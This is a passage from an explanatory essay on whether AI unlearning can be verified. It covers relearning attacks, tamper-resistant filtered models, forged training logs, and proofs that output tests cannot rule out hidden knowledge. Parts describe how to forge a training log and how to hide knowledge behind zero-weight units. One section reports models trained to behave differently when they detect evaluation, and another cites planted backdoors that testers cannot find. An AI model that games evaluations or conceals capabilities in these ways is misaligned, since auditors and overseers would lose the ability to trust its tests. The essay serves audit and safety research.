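The attack can work because the unlearning method treated T and V alike. If the method only discouraged the model from giving the answers, training on T may undo that effect for V as well.

They mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other texts, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from the dated events, a general knowledge exam, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They grouped the exam questions by whole subject areas instead of at random, so that the attacker's questions had little in common with the hidden ones. The unlearning used plain text and the attack used multiple-choice questions, so an unlearning method that suppressed only one format would fail.

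They report a *recovery rate*, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same attack. The rate was at least 88 percent for every method on all three datasets, counting only unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5 percent. If the original model scored 80 percent, the unlearned one would score at least 70 percent. A model that guessed among four options would score 25 percent, a recovery rate of about 31 percent, so the lowest realistic rate is well above zero.

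When Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning method RMU until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent, the attack still recovered most of the facts about dates. The need to keep the model useful therefore doesn't explain why the methods failed to remove these facts.

The results were different when the experimenters fine-tuned the model on made-up names and birth years and then tried to remove those facts. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU, but for the other two methods it fell below 35 percent, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse than what a model learns in its main training. An unlearning method that removes fine-tuned facts may therefore fail on knowledge from the main training.

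Because the birthdays were made up, the design could also be checked on a model that had never seen any of them. After training on T, that model scored at most 31 percent on V, so it learned little or nothing about V from T.

Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the knowledge was only suppressed. They trained the first half of the model's layers on the birthdays until the model answered 98 percent correctly. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half alone, while training the model to keep answering questions about other made-up people. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays marked for removal and stayed at 82 percent on the others. The attack quickly raised accuracy on the marked birthdays back to 83 percent. The test can therefore detect suppression that applies to some individuals but not to others of the same kind.

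A high score on V is strong evidence that the knowledge remained, but a low score is weaker evidence that it was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering the facts in T might not help recover those in V. The score also depends on the attacker's settings. Deeb and Roger tested a defence called RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful text. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model. They acknowledge that safety may not require complete removal, because information that is hard enough to reach may be safe in practice.

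The design doesn't work for skills, because nobody can split an ability such as writing code into independent pieces, give some to an attacker and test the others. For a skill, an auditor has to measure how quickly the model relearns it and compare that with a model that was never trained on it.

### How filtered models withstand attack

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* provide such a reference for hazardous biology. If the filters missed nothing important, the ratio for these models is 1 by definition, and attacking them measures its denominator.

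O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the terms for their filter. They went through the documents twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four attacks adjusted every weight, and the other two used LoRA, which takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted the attacks throughout. Earlier defences against this kind of tampering had consistently failed within a few hundred steps.

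For comparison, they applied two methods to the unfiltered model. The first, *circuit breaking*, trains a model so that hazardous text no longer produces the activations it used to. The second combines circuit breaking with *latent adversarial training*, in which the experimenters disturb the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Before any tampering, both methods kept scores about as low as filtering did. But the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning, so the ratio for the other two methods is below roughly 0.1.

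The difference was even clearer after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. The models with circuit breaking soon regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Circuit breaking must therefore have left the knowledge in the weights. By the recovery standard, filtering produced a model A and circuit breaking a model C, although the two had scored about the same on output tests.

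Filtering did worse against one attack, which altered the models' activations but not their weights. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, where circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted it better than filtering did. It failed when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the attack worked through general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. No defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a passage that contained the answer.

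A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the model is safe to release. The attack used less than 0.1 percent as many tokens as the models' original training and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. An auditor can use the ratio to judge whether the developer has removed the knowledge, but an official deciding on a release also needs to know how much computing and data recovery takes in absolute terms.

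For the same reason, a ratio well below 1 may still be useful. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect any increase in the cost of restoring a capability to reduce risk, particularly for a model that people can use only through the developer's service.

O'Brien and colleagues note that attacks other than the ones they chose might draw out more knowledge. A measured recovery cost is therefore an upper limit on the true one, since someone may find a more efficient attack. The ratio can consequently be too high or too low, depending on which of the two models the auditor attacked less skilfully. Other researchers have since reanalysed the released models to examine whether recovery cost measures knowledge at all.

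### Precedents in disk erasure and data protection

People who dispose of old computers have long judged erasure by how much effort it would take to recover the data. Many organisations follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". It grades methods by the attacker they are meant to defeat. *Clearing* a drive protects it against simple recovery tools, and *purging* protects it against a state-of-the-art laboratory. In the terms used for models, each grade specifies an attack family.

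One approved method, *cryptographic erase*, leaves all the data on the drive. The drive has encrypted everything it stores, and the owner destroys the key. Someone who finds the drive can read the encrypted data but can't decode it. With a 128-bit key and a sound cipher, they would have to search about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, which would take a machine trying a trillion keys a second about 10^19 years.

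The drive still holds the information by Deeb and Roger's criterion, because normally only the right key turns a long encrypted document into readable text. Someone who judges removal by recovery cost would say the document is gone, and would also accept a model that kept its virology knowledge in a form nobody could ever unlock. That seems right for most practical purposes, but only if nobody has kept a copy of the key. NIST says the new edition adds guidance on how to destroy keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages.

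The comparison with model weights holds because both standards define success by what an attacker with given resources can do. It fails when someone has to prove that recovery is difficult. The owner of an encrypted drive knows what the key is, can destroy it, and can estimate the attacker's work from its length. Decades of attempts to break ciphers support that estimate. Unlearning methods for large language models have no key and no comparable estimate. The developer knows only that the attacks tried so far took a lot of work. In Proud and Fram's Perl experiment, eight examples were enough to undo much of the unlearning.

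A blank drive also differs from a model that never learned something, because nobody can reconstruct a lost letter by feeding the drive other people's letters. The guidelines therefore don't need a reference to compare with. A model can relearn virology from published papers, so recovery cost has to be a ratio to the cost of teaching the same material to a reference model that was never trained on it. The drive is a better comparison for private facts that appear nowhere else. An attacker can't teach a patient's diagnosis to the reference model without already knowing it, so any successful recovery from the unlearned model shows that its weights held the diagnosis.

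European data-protection law has a similar test. Information counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the law, if nobody could link it to a person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. The model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting a person's data from its parameters or obtaining it through questions is insignificant.

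When regulators judge which means are reasonably likely to be used, they should consider the cost and time an attacker would need, the other information available to the attacker, current technology and how it is developing, and who has access to the model. The Board expects that a public model may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use, because an unknown number of people may attack the public one with unknown methods. It also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks.

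This legal test is stricter than the ratio in one way, because the chance has to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used. A ratio for reaching 60 percent on a set of questions could be close to 1 even if one patient's record could be recovered immediately. For private data, an auditor would therefore have to set τ at the recovery of a single record. The legal test also doesn't compare the model with one never trained on the data, so a regulator has to decide how much effort is more than anyone is likely to make, and that judgement may change as attacks become easier.

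The opinion partly supports the view that a model's present state matters more than its history. The Board considers that if a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then makes the model anonymous, the data-protection regulation would not apply to the model's later operation, provided that this operation involves no personal data. But the developer has to prove that the model is anonymous, and the Board wants regulators to check records of where the training data came from, what the developer did to limit personal data, and who tested the model and how. If the regulator can't confirm from them that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has failed its duty of accountability, whatever the tests on the model showed.

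## The view that only the training record decides

The European Data Protection Board wants regulators to look at records as well as tests of the model. A stricter view is that only the training record can settle whether a model learned from particular material, because that is a question about the past. Two students can hand in the same correct answer when only one of them copied it, and nobody can tell which from the answer alone.

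Thudi and colleagues object to the usual standard, under which a model has unlearned some data if training without the data could have produced its weights. They argue that training with the data can sometimes produce the same weights, so a developer could leave the model untouched and still meet the standard. This means neither the final weights nor the series of weights leading up to them can establish removal, so Thudi and colleagues want developers to prove which procedure they ran. Certified removal also needs this proof, because its certificate holds only if the developer ran the certified algorithm.

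### How different data can produce the same weights

Each training step uses the average effect of a batch of examples:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇L(w_t, x_i),

where w_t is the weights after t steps, b is the number of examples in the batch and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇L(w_t, x_i) gives the direction in which the model's error on example x_i grows fastest.

A batch affects a training step only through the average of its gradients. In a model with a single weight, batches with gradients 2 and 4 or 1 and 5 have the same effect, since both average 3. In a real model the averages have to agree for every weight, which is much harder, but large batches make close agreement more likely. If the examples come independently from one source and their gradients have a total variance of σ², the average of b gradients has a variance of σ²/b. The chance that this average lies ε or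 more from its expected value is then at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 1,000, this bound is 10 percent, so the averages of two such batches lie within 0.2 of each other at least 81 percent of the time.

Thudi and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole training runs. They prove that for any tolerance above zero, there are datasets whose training run could be matched at each step, to within that tolerance, using entirely different examples. The proof assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and draw new examples indefinitely. It shows that such datasets exist but does not describe them. Alkhatib and colleagues overstate the theorem when they cite it as showing that the two runs can be identical, because the tolerance is never zero.

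### How someone could forge a training record

The most detailed kind of training record is a log of the weights, batch and settings at every step. To check a step, an auditor loads the logged weights, trains on the logged batch and compares the result with the next weights in the log. The auditor accepts a small difference because computers don't reproduce training exactly.

Researchers designed such logs, called *proofs of learning*, to show who had trained a model. A thief who has only the finished model would struggle to invent a plausible history for it. But a developer who wants to hide the use of one patient's record already has the true log and needs to falsify only some of its steps:

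1. The developer finds every step whose batch contained the record.
2. For each of these steps, it draws many alternative batches from the rest of the data.
3. It computes the update that each alternative would have caused.
4. It logs the alternative whose update comes closest to the real one, and leaves the logged weights as they were.

The log now omits the record, although the model was trained on it. Thudi and colleagues tried this forgery on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the recomputed weights differed from the logged ones by about 10⁻⁶. They call these results initial and expect an arms race between forgers and auditors.

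A forged log differs from honest training on other data because the forger chooses each replacement batch to imitate the hidden record's effect, so that record still shaped the weights. An auditor therefore needs evidence of how the developer chose the batches, as well as a list of them. Thudi and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof that the developer carried out each computation as stated, but they point out that a developer could honestly carry out a computation on a forged batch. Some control over where the data came from would still be necessary. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes *zero-knowledge* proofs of unlearning, which are designed to resist the known forging methods and would let a developer prove that data was unlearned without revealing it.

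### Whether forgeries survive recomputation

Whether an auditor catches a forgery depends on how much error the auditor accepts. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues allow no error and give conditions that an auditor can check efficiently at a logged step. They prove that a step meeting these conditions cannot be forged. Every step they sampled met the conditions, including steps that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. In a talk on the paper, Baluta presented the test as a way to resolve lawsuits in which artists accuse AI companies of training on their work.

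But an auditor can insist on zero error only with the original hardware, software and random seeds. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result, and graphics processors (GPUs) often change that order to save time. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest recomputation varies. For the same type of digit-reading network, with batches of 100, the largest errors were roughly as follows:

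| Recomputation | Same GPU model | Different GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed order of operations | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

An error of 10⁻⁶, as in the forgery by Thudi and colleagues, would stand out on the original type of GPU but could pass for ordinary numerical noise on a different one. An auditor who set the threshold at 10⁻⁸ to be safe would also reject an honest developer who had used other hardware.

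Suliman and colleagues then ran the existing forging methods on several small networks. When they replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the honest noise in the two more precise number formats they tested. It was still about 100 times the noise in bfloat16, a less precise format that is common in large-scale training. The error was smallest relative to the noise when they replaced a single example in a bfloat16 batch of 100. In that case it was sometimes no larger than the noise, though it varied a lot between examples and stages of training.

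Hiding one patient's record is therefore easier than hiding a whole subject. To hide virology, a developer would have to imitate the effect of many documents using text about other things. However, the largest network in these tests had 5.7 million weights, so the results may not apply to language models with billions. Recomputing every step may also be impossible for a large model.

Better forging methods might still be possible. Suliman and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network, an update computed from a single example never exactly matches one computed from a different example, provided both have ordinary labels. Updates from larger batches can match exactly, and if the network's first layer is narrow enough, there are infinitely many matches. But these matches may require impossible inputs, such as images with pixel values outside the range 0 to 255, which an auditor would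 reject. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid match is computationally infeasible.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare usable forgeries are. Under their assumptions, the volume of data points that imitate a given gradient to within a small ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is the number of directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. If ε = 0.01 and d − r = 100, this factor is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A forger would therefore have to use very unusual data, which an auditor could in principle detect with statistical tests, although the result doesn't identify a test that would catch every forger.

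### Deletion by subtraction

For some simple models, a developer can delete data exactly and an auditor can confirm it by refitting the model. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, build image classifiers whose weights come from formulas instead of gradual training. Fixed filters turn each image into a list of numbers, and a formula then fits the weights that map these numbers to labels. With a single feature x and label y, the formula is

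w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ),

where λ is a constant that keeps the weight from growing too large. Take the examples (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), with λ = 1. The sums are 29 and 14, so w = 29/15, or about 1.93. To delete (3, 7), the developer subtracts 21 from the first sum and 9 from the second, which gives w = 8/6, or about 1.33. Fitting the remaining two examples from scratch gives exactly the same weight.

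The full method is more complicated because the system also chooses λ from a list and labels some images itself. A deletion could change one of these choices and everything that depends on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far a deletion can shift the scores behind each choice, and recheck only the choices that this shift could change. In 2,400 deletion requests across three image datasets, the result matched full retraining every time, up to rounding error.

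The guarantee lowers accuracy. When it covers every weight, the classifier labels only 49 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10 percent for random guessing among the ten classes. Using features from a large pretrained network raises accuracy to 98 percent, but the guarantee then doesn't cover anything that network learned in its own training. The same limit would be serious for a language model, which gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test any language models.

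Exact deletion can also reveal who asked for it. In tests on small models deliberately fitted too closely to their data, an attacker who compared the versions before and after a deletion could usually pick out the deleted records, scoring between 0.89 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the new version, the attacker did no better than chance.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the way a model is computed can prove forgetting, but its outputs can't. They also prove this for ordinary trained networks. But their proof of forgetting covers only the influence of particular records, and a model may still contain the same information from other sources.

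### What a clean record leaves open

Even if a genuine record shows that the developer left out every document on a list, the model may still have learned what the documents said, because other material can imply it. For example, if an omitted file gave a patient's date of birth, a retained article might give her twin's. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a similar case, in which language models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels could still infer much about the stories from sources such as Wikipedia.

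Much the same applies when many documents teach one thing. Triantafillou and colleagues use *cross-influence*, a variant of Feldman's memorisation score, to measure how much training on one example changes a model's answer to another. If a hundred papers describe the same laboratory technique, this measure is close to zero for any one of them. The developer has to leave out all hundred, and probably the papers from which a reader could work out the technique.

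Filters may miss some documents that teach a technique. For example, a description in everyday language could pass the keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues used. The training record would then correctly show that the developer had removed every flagged document, even though some documents that teach the technique remained in the training data.

### When an evaluator needs the reference

If retained material can teach some of the missing facts, an evaluator needs to know how many of those facts an unlearned model should still lack. A reference model never trained on the removed material would show this, but usually nobody has built one. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) studies when an evaluator can choose among several unlearned models without that reference.

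They measure knowledge by *loss*. A model that gives the right answer a probability of p has a loss of −ln p, so a loss of 0.5 means a probability of 61 percent and a loss of 8 means 0.03 percent. Let τ* be the reference's loss on the forgotten facts. An adequate candidate has a loss of at least τ* on those facts and is close to the reference overall. Without the reference, the evaluator can observe

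- each candidate's loss on the forgotten facts;
- the original model's loss on similar facts that nobody taught it;
- how much each candidate still differs from the original model on other text after relearning the forgotten facts.

We call these observations X. Yang and Yeung's *identifiability theorem* is that, under two assumptions, a rule that always picks an adequate candidate from X exists if and only if X determines τ*.

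One direction of the proof gives a procedure for choosing a candidate. The evaluator calculates τ* from X, discards every candidate whose loss is below τ*, and picks the remaining one that differs least from the original after relearning. The first assumption implies that this candidate is close to the reference.

The argument for the other direction uses two cases with the same X. In one, the retained data provide no evidence of the forgotten facts, so the reference has a high loss. In the other, the retained data imply them and its loss is low. Any rule based on X must pick the same candidate in both cases. By the second assumption, no candidate is adequate in both, so the rule fails in at least one. The argument relies heavily on that assumption, because in practice one candidate might be adequate in both. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, and they don't rule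 out success for an evaluator who can inspect the weights or knows how the developer trained the model.

When the forgotten facts are made up and unrelated to anything retained, the evaluator may be able to estimate τ* from other made-up facts that the model never learned. This method fails on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors that Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. The reference model was trained on 90 percent of the benchmark, excluding the part to be forgotten. Its loss was about 0.5 to 2 on the missing answers and about 8 on new questions from outside the benchmark. A test that required candidates to have as high a loss on the missing answers as on the new questions rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. The reference model itself falls far short of that loss, although its training record is clean.

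It is less clear how much knowledge the reference model had of the missing authors. Yang and Yeung describe the answers as inferable from style. A model can get a fairly low loss by predicting the wording of a typical answer, even if it cannot name an invented author's birthplace. TOFU therefore shows that an evaluator can set the wrong target for forgetting, but it is weaker evidence that models reconstruct specific facts.

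Yang and Yeung also propose a way to recognise inferable facts without building the reference. They prompt the base model, which has never learned the fact, with the retained evidence for it and measure the model's loss on the answer. They then subtract the loss of the model that trained on the fact. A difference near zero suggests that the fact can be inferred from the retained material. In a controlled experiment with 25 cases, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the reference and the trained model. Its average error was 1.7, so it is better for ranking facts than for setting an exact threshold. The evaluator also has to know which retained texts support the fact, and a good training record could help with that.

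Even a complete list of the training data may not determine exactly what a model knows. Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference model several times in each of five model families. In the median family, for one fact in ten, the loss changed by more than 0.93 between versions, so the probability of the right answer changed by a factor of at least 2.5.

The record view is most convincing when the complaint is about the use of the data, as it often is under data-protection law. It is harder to defend when the concern is a dangerous technique. Suppose a developer changed a model's weights to exactly what training without the material would have produced. An attacker could get nothing more from them than from model A. Under the strict version of the view, that model would still fail because of its history, while a filtered model that had inferred the technique from the papers left in its training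 data would pass.

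## Why a model that still knows can pass any finite set of output tests

An auditor who can neither examine a model's weights nor trust its training record can only test its outputs. However many questions the auditor asks, a model that still holds the target knowledge could give the same answers as a reference model that was never trained on it. This argument has three versions of different strength, in which the model matches the reference on a finite list of inputs, on every possible input, or on every input that a tester with realistic computing power could find.

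### A finite list of questions

Suppose an auditor plans to ask 1,000 questions. A developer could write a program that contains both model A, which was never trained on the material, and the original model, which knows it. The program sends any prompt on the auditor's list to model A and every other prompt to the original. Its answers on the test, and their probabilities, match model A's exactly, but it might still explain all of the material when asked a question that isn't on the list.

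Passing a longer test only requires a longer list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts, so any test can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Yang and Yeung make this argument about tests that only send prompts to a model and read its outputs. They don't write it out as a theorem, but they do state its limits. It concerns an auditor who has no reference model and wants a test that works for any model that anyone could build. They leave open whether certification is possible for an auditor who can

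- inspect the weights;
- rely on knowledge of how the developer trained the model;
- assume that the developer used one of a restricted set of methods;
- choose questions at random or in response to earlier answers.

Random and adaptive questions matter because the developer in the example had to know the list in advance. For any list there is a model that passes it, but that model may fail a different list. If the auditor draws the questions at random and keeps them secret, a cheating developer has to match the reference on nearly everything the auditor might ask.

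Even a simple disguise can be inconsistent. Yang and Yeung built a program that sent prompts about the forgotten subjects to a base model that had never learned the facts, and all other prompts to a model that had. They then compared the program's loss with the base model's. The losses were identical on the forgotten facts, because the base model was answering. They differed on other made-up facts that neither model had learned, because training had slightly changed the second model's answers to everything. This mismatch revealed the disguise in most trials.

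### The same problem in tests of alignment

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a parallel result for tests of whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. Any such test covers a finite set of conversations, and the model may detect a signal z that suggests it is being tested. Let π(a | h, z) be the probability that a model takes action a after conversation h and signal z. Two models can have the same π throughout the test and different π elsewhere.

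The probability of any test record is the product of the chance that the tester sends each message and the chance that the model gives each reply. These chances are the same for the two models, so each possible record has the same probability with either model. Therefore, no rule that uses only the record can tell the models apart.

The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro calls this assumption expressive richness and presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. The assumption would fail for a class of models so simple that their behaviour on the test determined their behaviour everywhere. For example, if every model were a straight line, two points would be enough to determine the whole line. Large neural networks are much more flexible. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta,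 to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, and it behaved differently on prompts that had the same meaning but lacked the signal.

A model could withhold knowledge only when a question is formatted like a test. Every WMDP question, for instance, has four answer options, and few people who want help with an experiment would write their question that way.

Santos-Grueiro also limits how much a model can exploit such signals. Let R record whether the model is being tested or used, with both equally likely, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The probability of any action can then differ between testing and use by at most

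√(2 · I(Z; R)),

where I is mutual information, calculated with natural logarithms. If the observations carry 0.005 units of information about R, the difference is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. A perfect signal carries about 0.69 units, and the formula then allows any difference at all. An auditor can therefore gain a lot by making tests look like ordinary use. But the bound concerns a model's average behaviour across the prompts it receives, so it gives little comfort about a rare prompt that an attacker has picked with care.

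### Questions chosen in response to answers

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, work out how much follow-up questions could help an auditor. Their auditor may ask T questions, base each one on earlier answers, make random choices, and calculate any score from the full exchange. The auditor's *advantage* is the difference between the chance of accepting a properly unlearned model and the chance of accepting a deceptive one.

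They prove that this advantage can't exceed the *total variation distance* between the two models' records, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of records. If the records have the same distribution, the advantage is zero. Switching from accuracy to confidence or membership inference then doesn't help the tester, because all of these scores are computed from the same record.

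Small differences between replies can add up, however. Suppose that after any exchange, the distributions of the next reply differ by at most ε. The advantage over T questions is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 0.001, this limit is about 10 percent after 100 questions and 63 percent after 1,000. A tester who asks enough questions might therefore expose an imperfect copy. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the best available test may do much worse.

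This result also requires more than the argument about a fixed list does, because the deceptive model's replies must be close to the reference's after every question the tester could ask.

### Identical outputs on every input

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how to construct a model that meets this condition exactly. Let f be the original model and h_f(x) the activations of its last hidden layer for input x. Let g be any other model, such as the never-trained reference, with output V · h_g(x) + b. The construction puts the two hidden layers side by side and connects the old one to the output with weights of zero:

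new output = V · h_g(x) + 0 · h_f(x) + b = g(x).

Because this equation holds for every x, the new model gets the same score as g on any test that uses only outputs, including a direct comparison with the reference. Its hidden layer still carries all of the original model's features, so any linear probe that works on f also works on the new model if the extra units are given zero weight. The best linear probe on the new model is therefore at least as good as the best one on f, although a probe trained on few examples might do worse because it has more weights to fit.

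For example, an invented model with two hidden units scores virus samples from two measurements, x₁ and x₂. The first unit computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂, which the model learned from harmless textbooks. The second computes h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, a measure of danger that the model learned from papers the developer wants to remove. The original model's output is h₁ + h₂. Model A was not trained on the papers, so it has only the first unit and outputs h₁. Model C has both units but multiplies h₂ by zero, so it also outputs h₁.

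| Sample (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Original output | Model A output | Model C output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Models A and C give the same output for every sample, including these two. But someone who can read C's activations will see a 1 for the first sample and a 5 for the second, and can tell which is more dangerous.

An attacker can restore the knowledge just by changing the zero to a one. Suppose the attacker knows that the second sample should score 8 and fine-tunes only that weight, using half the squared error as the loss. The error is 3 − 8 = −5 and the unit's activation is 5, so the gradient is −25. With a step size of 0.04, one training step moves the weight from 0 to 1. Model C then gives the first sample its original score of 4, which the attacker never supplied. The attacker would need at least two samples to teach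 model A the same formula, because the formula has two unknown coefficients.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe a cruder edit that defeats the most common output score. An image classifier usually has one output unit per class, and a developer can delete the unit for the class to be forgotten. Accuracy on that class falls to zero, accuracy on the other classes can't fall, and the hidden layers don't change. Unlike the padded model, the edited classifier may not match the reference's probabilities, so a more careful output test might detect the edit.

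### When outputs do determine the weights

The zero-weight construction requires a class of models that allows extra units. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that without them, outputs can be sufficient. Suppose the formulas for h₁ and h₂ are public and fixed, and training sets only the two outgoing weights, v₁ and v₂. The outputs for the two samples then give

3v₁ + v₂ = 3 and 3v₁ + 5v₂ = 3.

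The only solution is v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, so from two answers the auditor can work out everything the model learned.

In a large network, training also sets the hidden features, and the outputs leave much more undetermined. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) calculate exactly how much for a simple network that multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ produce the same outputs, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, but the hidden activations can be completely different. This and other kinds of freedom allow the hidden layer to take almost any form. Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden activations of a set of items, plotted as points, drew an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

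The same freedom makes hidden features harder to spot. An auditor with the weights might notice a block of exact zeros, but two copies of h₂ with outgoing weights of 1 and −1 would cancel out without needing those zeros.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves a similar theorem without adding units. Suppose a model's output is h₁ + h₂ and its activations for a forgotten example are (3, 1). Adding (1, −1) changes the activations to (4, 0) but leaves the output at 4. In general, if the output layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, adding any vector z with Wz = 0 doesn't change the output. The proof starts from a retrained model and adds such a vector to its activations on the forgotten examples only. The outputs still match the retrained model's, but a linear probe can detect the shift.

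This theorem is weaker than Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result. It guarantees identical outputs only on the examples in the dataset, and the added vector marks the forgotten examples but need not contain anything the model learned from them. Yong and colleagues call the theorem modest and use it to motivate their experiments on hidden layers.

It also requires an output layer whose input can change in some ways without affecting its output. In an image classifier with 512 final activations and 10 classes, those activations can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting the output. A language model usually has many more tokens in its vocabulary than final activations, so its output layer may have no such directions. The hidden difference would then have to be in an earlier layer, where later computation could cancel it.

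### Testers with limited computing power

A tester may miss the inputs on which a model's outputs differ from the reference's if finding them would take too much computation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a difference in a model that a tester cannot feasibly find by querying it. The person who planted it can still trigger it at will.

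### What random sampling can show

An auditor can still measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose a share p of users' questions would get a bad reply. The chance of seeing no bad replies to n independent questions from the same source is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants 95 percent confidence finds the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

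If 10,000 questions produce no bad replies, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. With 300 questions the limit is about 1 percent, and with a million it is about 0.0003 percent.

The calculation does not depend on what is inside the model, so it holds even if someone built model C to deceive. It does require that the auditor can recognise a bad reply and that the service cannot tell the auditor from other users.

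Sampling prompts gives almost no protection against a rare phrase that someone has chosen in advance. If one in a billion ordinary prompts contains the phrase, a sample of 10,000 has about one chance in 100,000 of including it, but someone who knows the phrase can use it in every prompt.

A test can also use too few facts for any model to fail. Yang and Yeung originally planned to compare each model's losses on four forgotten facts with its losses on four facts it had never learned. Eight ranked values can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even the most extreme result would happen by chance once in 70 times. Because 20 models were tested together, the statistical correction required a result that would happen by chance at most once in 400 times before any model could fail. Every model would therefore have passed, however much it still knew. Raising the number of never-learned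 facts to 16 increased the possible divisions to 4,845, which made it possible for a model to fail.

### Untested inputs and untested changes to the weights

Asking more questions can reduce an auditor's uncertainty about untested inputs, but it doesn't help in the same way with untested changes to the weights. A model with weights θ gives the output f(x; θ) on input x. An output test measures f(x; θ) for the weights the developer supplied, whereas someone who fine-tunes the model will use f(x; θ + Δ), where Δ is the change to the weights. Two models can give the same output on every x before fine-tuning and very different outputs after the same Δ.

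In the two-unit example, raising the zero weight in model C to 0.1 increases its score for the first sample by 0.1 and its score for the second by 0.5. These changes follow the danger formula exactly. Model A has no unit that computes the formula, so no small adjustment to an existing connection would restore it.

Braun and colleagues showed the same thing with random noise. They trained networks to read handwritten digits, then added hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which left every output the same. The expanded networks did no worse than the originals when noise was added to the images, but their errors rose faster when noise was added to the weights.

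However, an auditor could not treat this sensitivity to noise as proof of hidden knowledge. Braun and colleagues also rescaled weights in a way that preserved every output and added no features, and those networks were more sensitive to noise too. Adding noise can show that two sets of weights differ, but it doesn't show what the extra units represent.

Weights can change without an attacker. Developers often fine-tune a model again to improve it, or save memory by storing its weights with fewer digits, a process called *quantization*. Yang and Yeung note that quantization often restores material that a model had apparently forgotten. Quantization would probably not expose the zero-weight construction, because a zero normally stays zero after rounding. An auditor can check the effects of some weight changes by fine-tuning the model, but whether a model could be built to pass those checks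 too is a separate question.

### Whether ordinary unlearning produces such models

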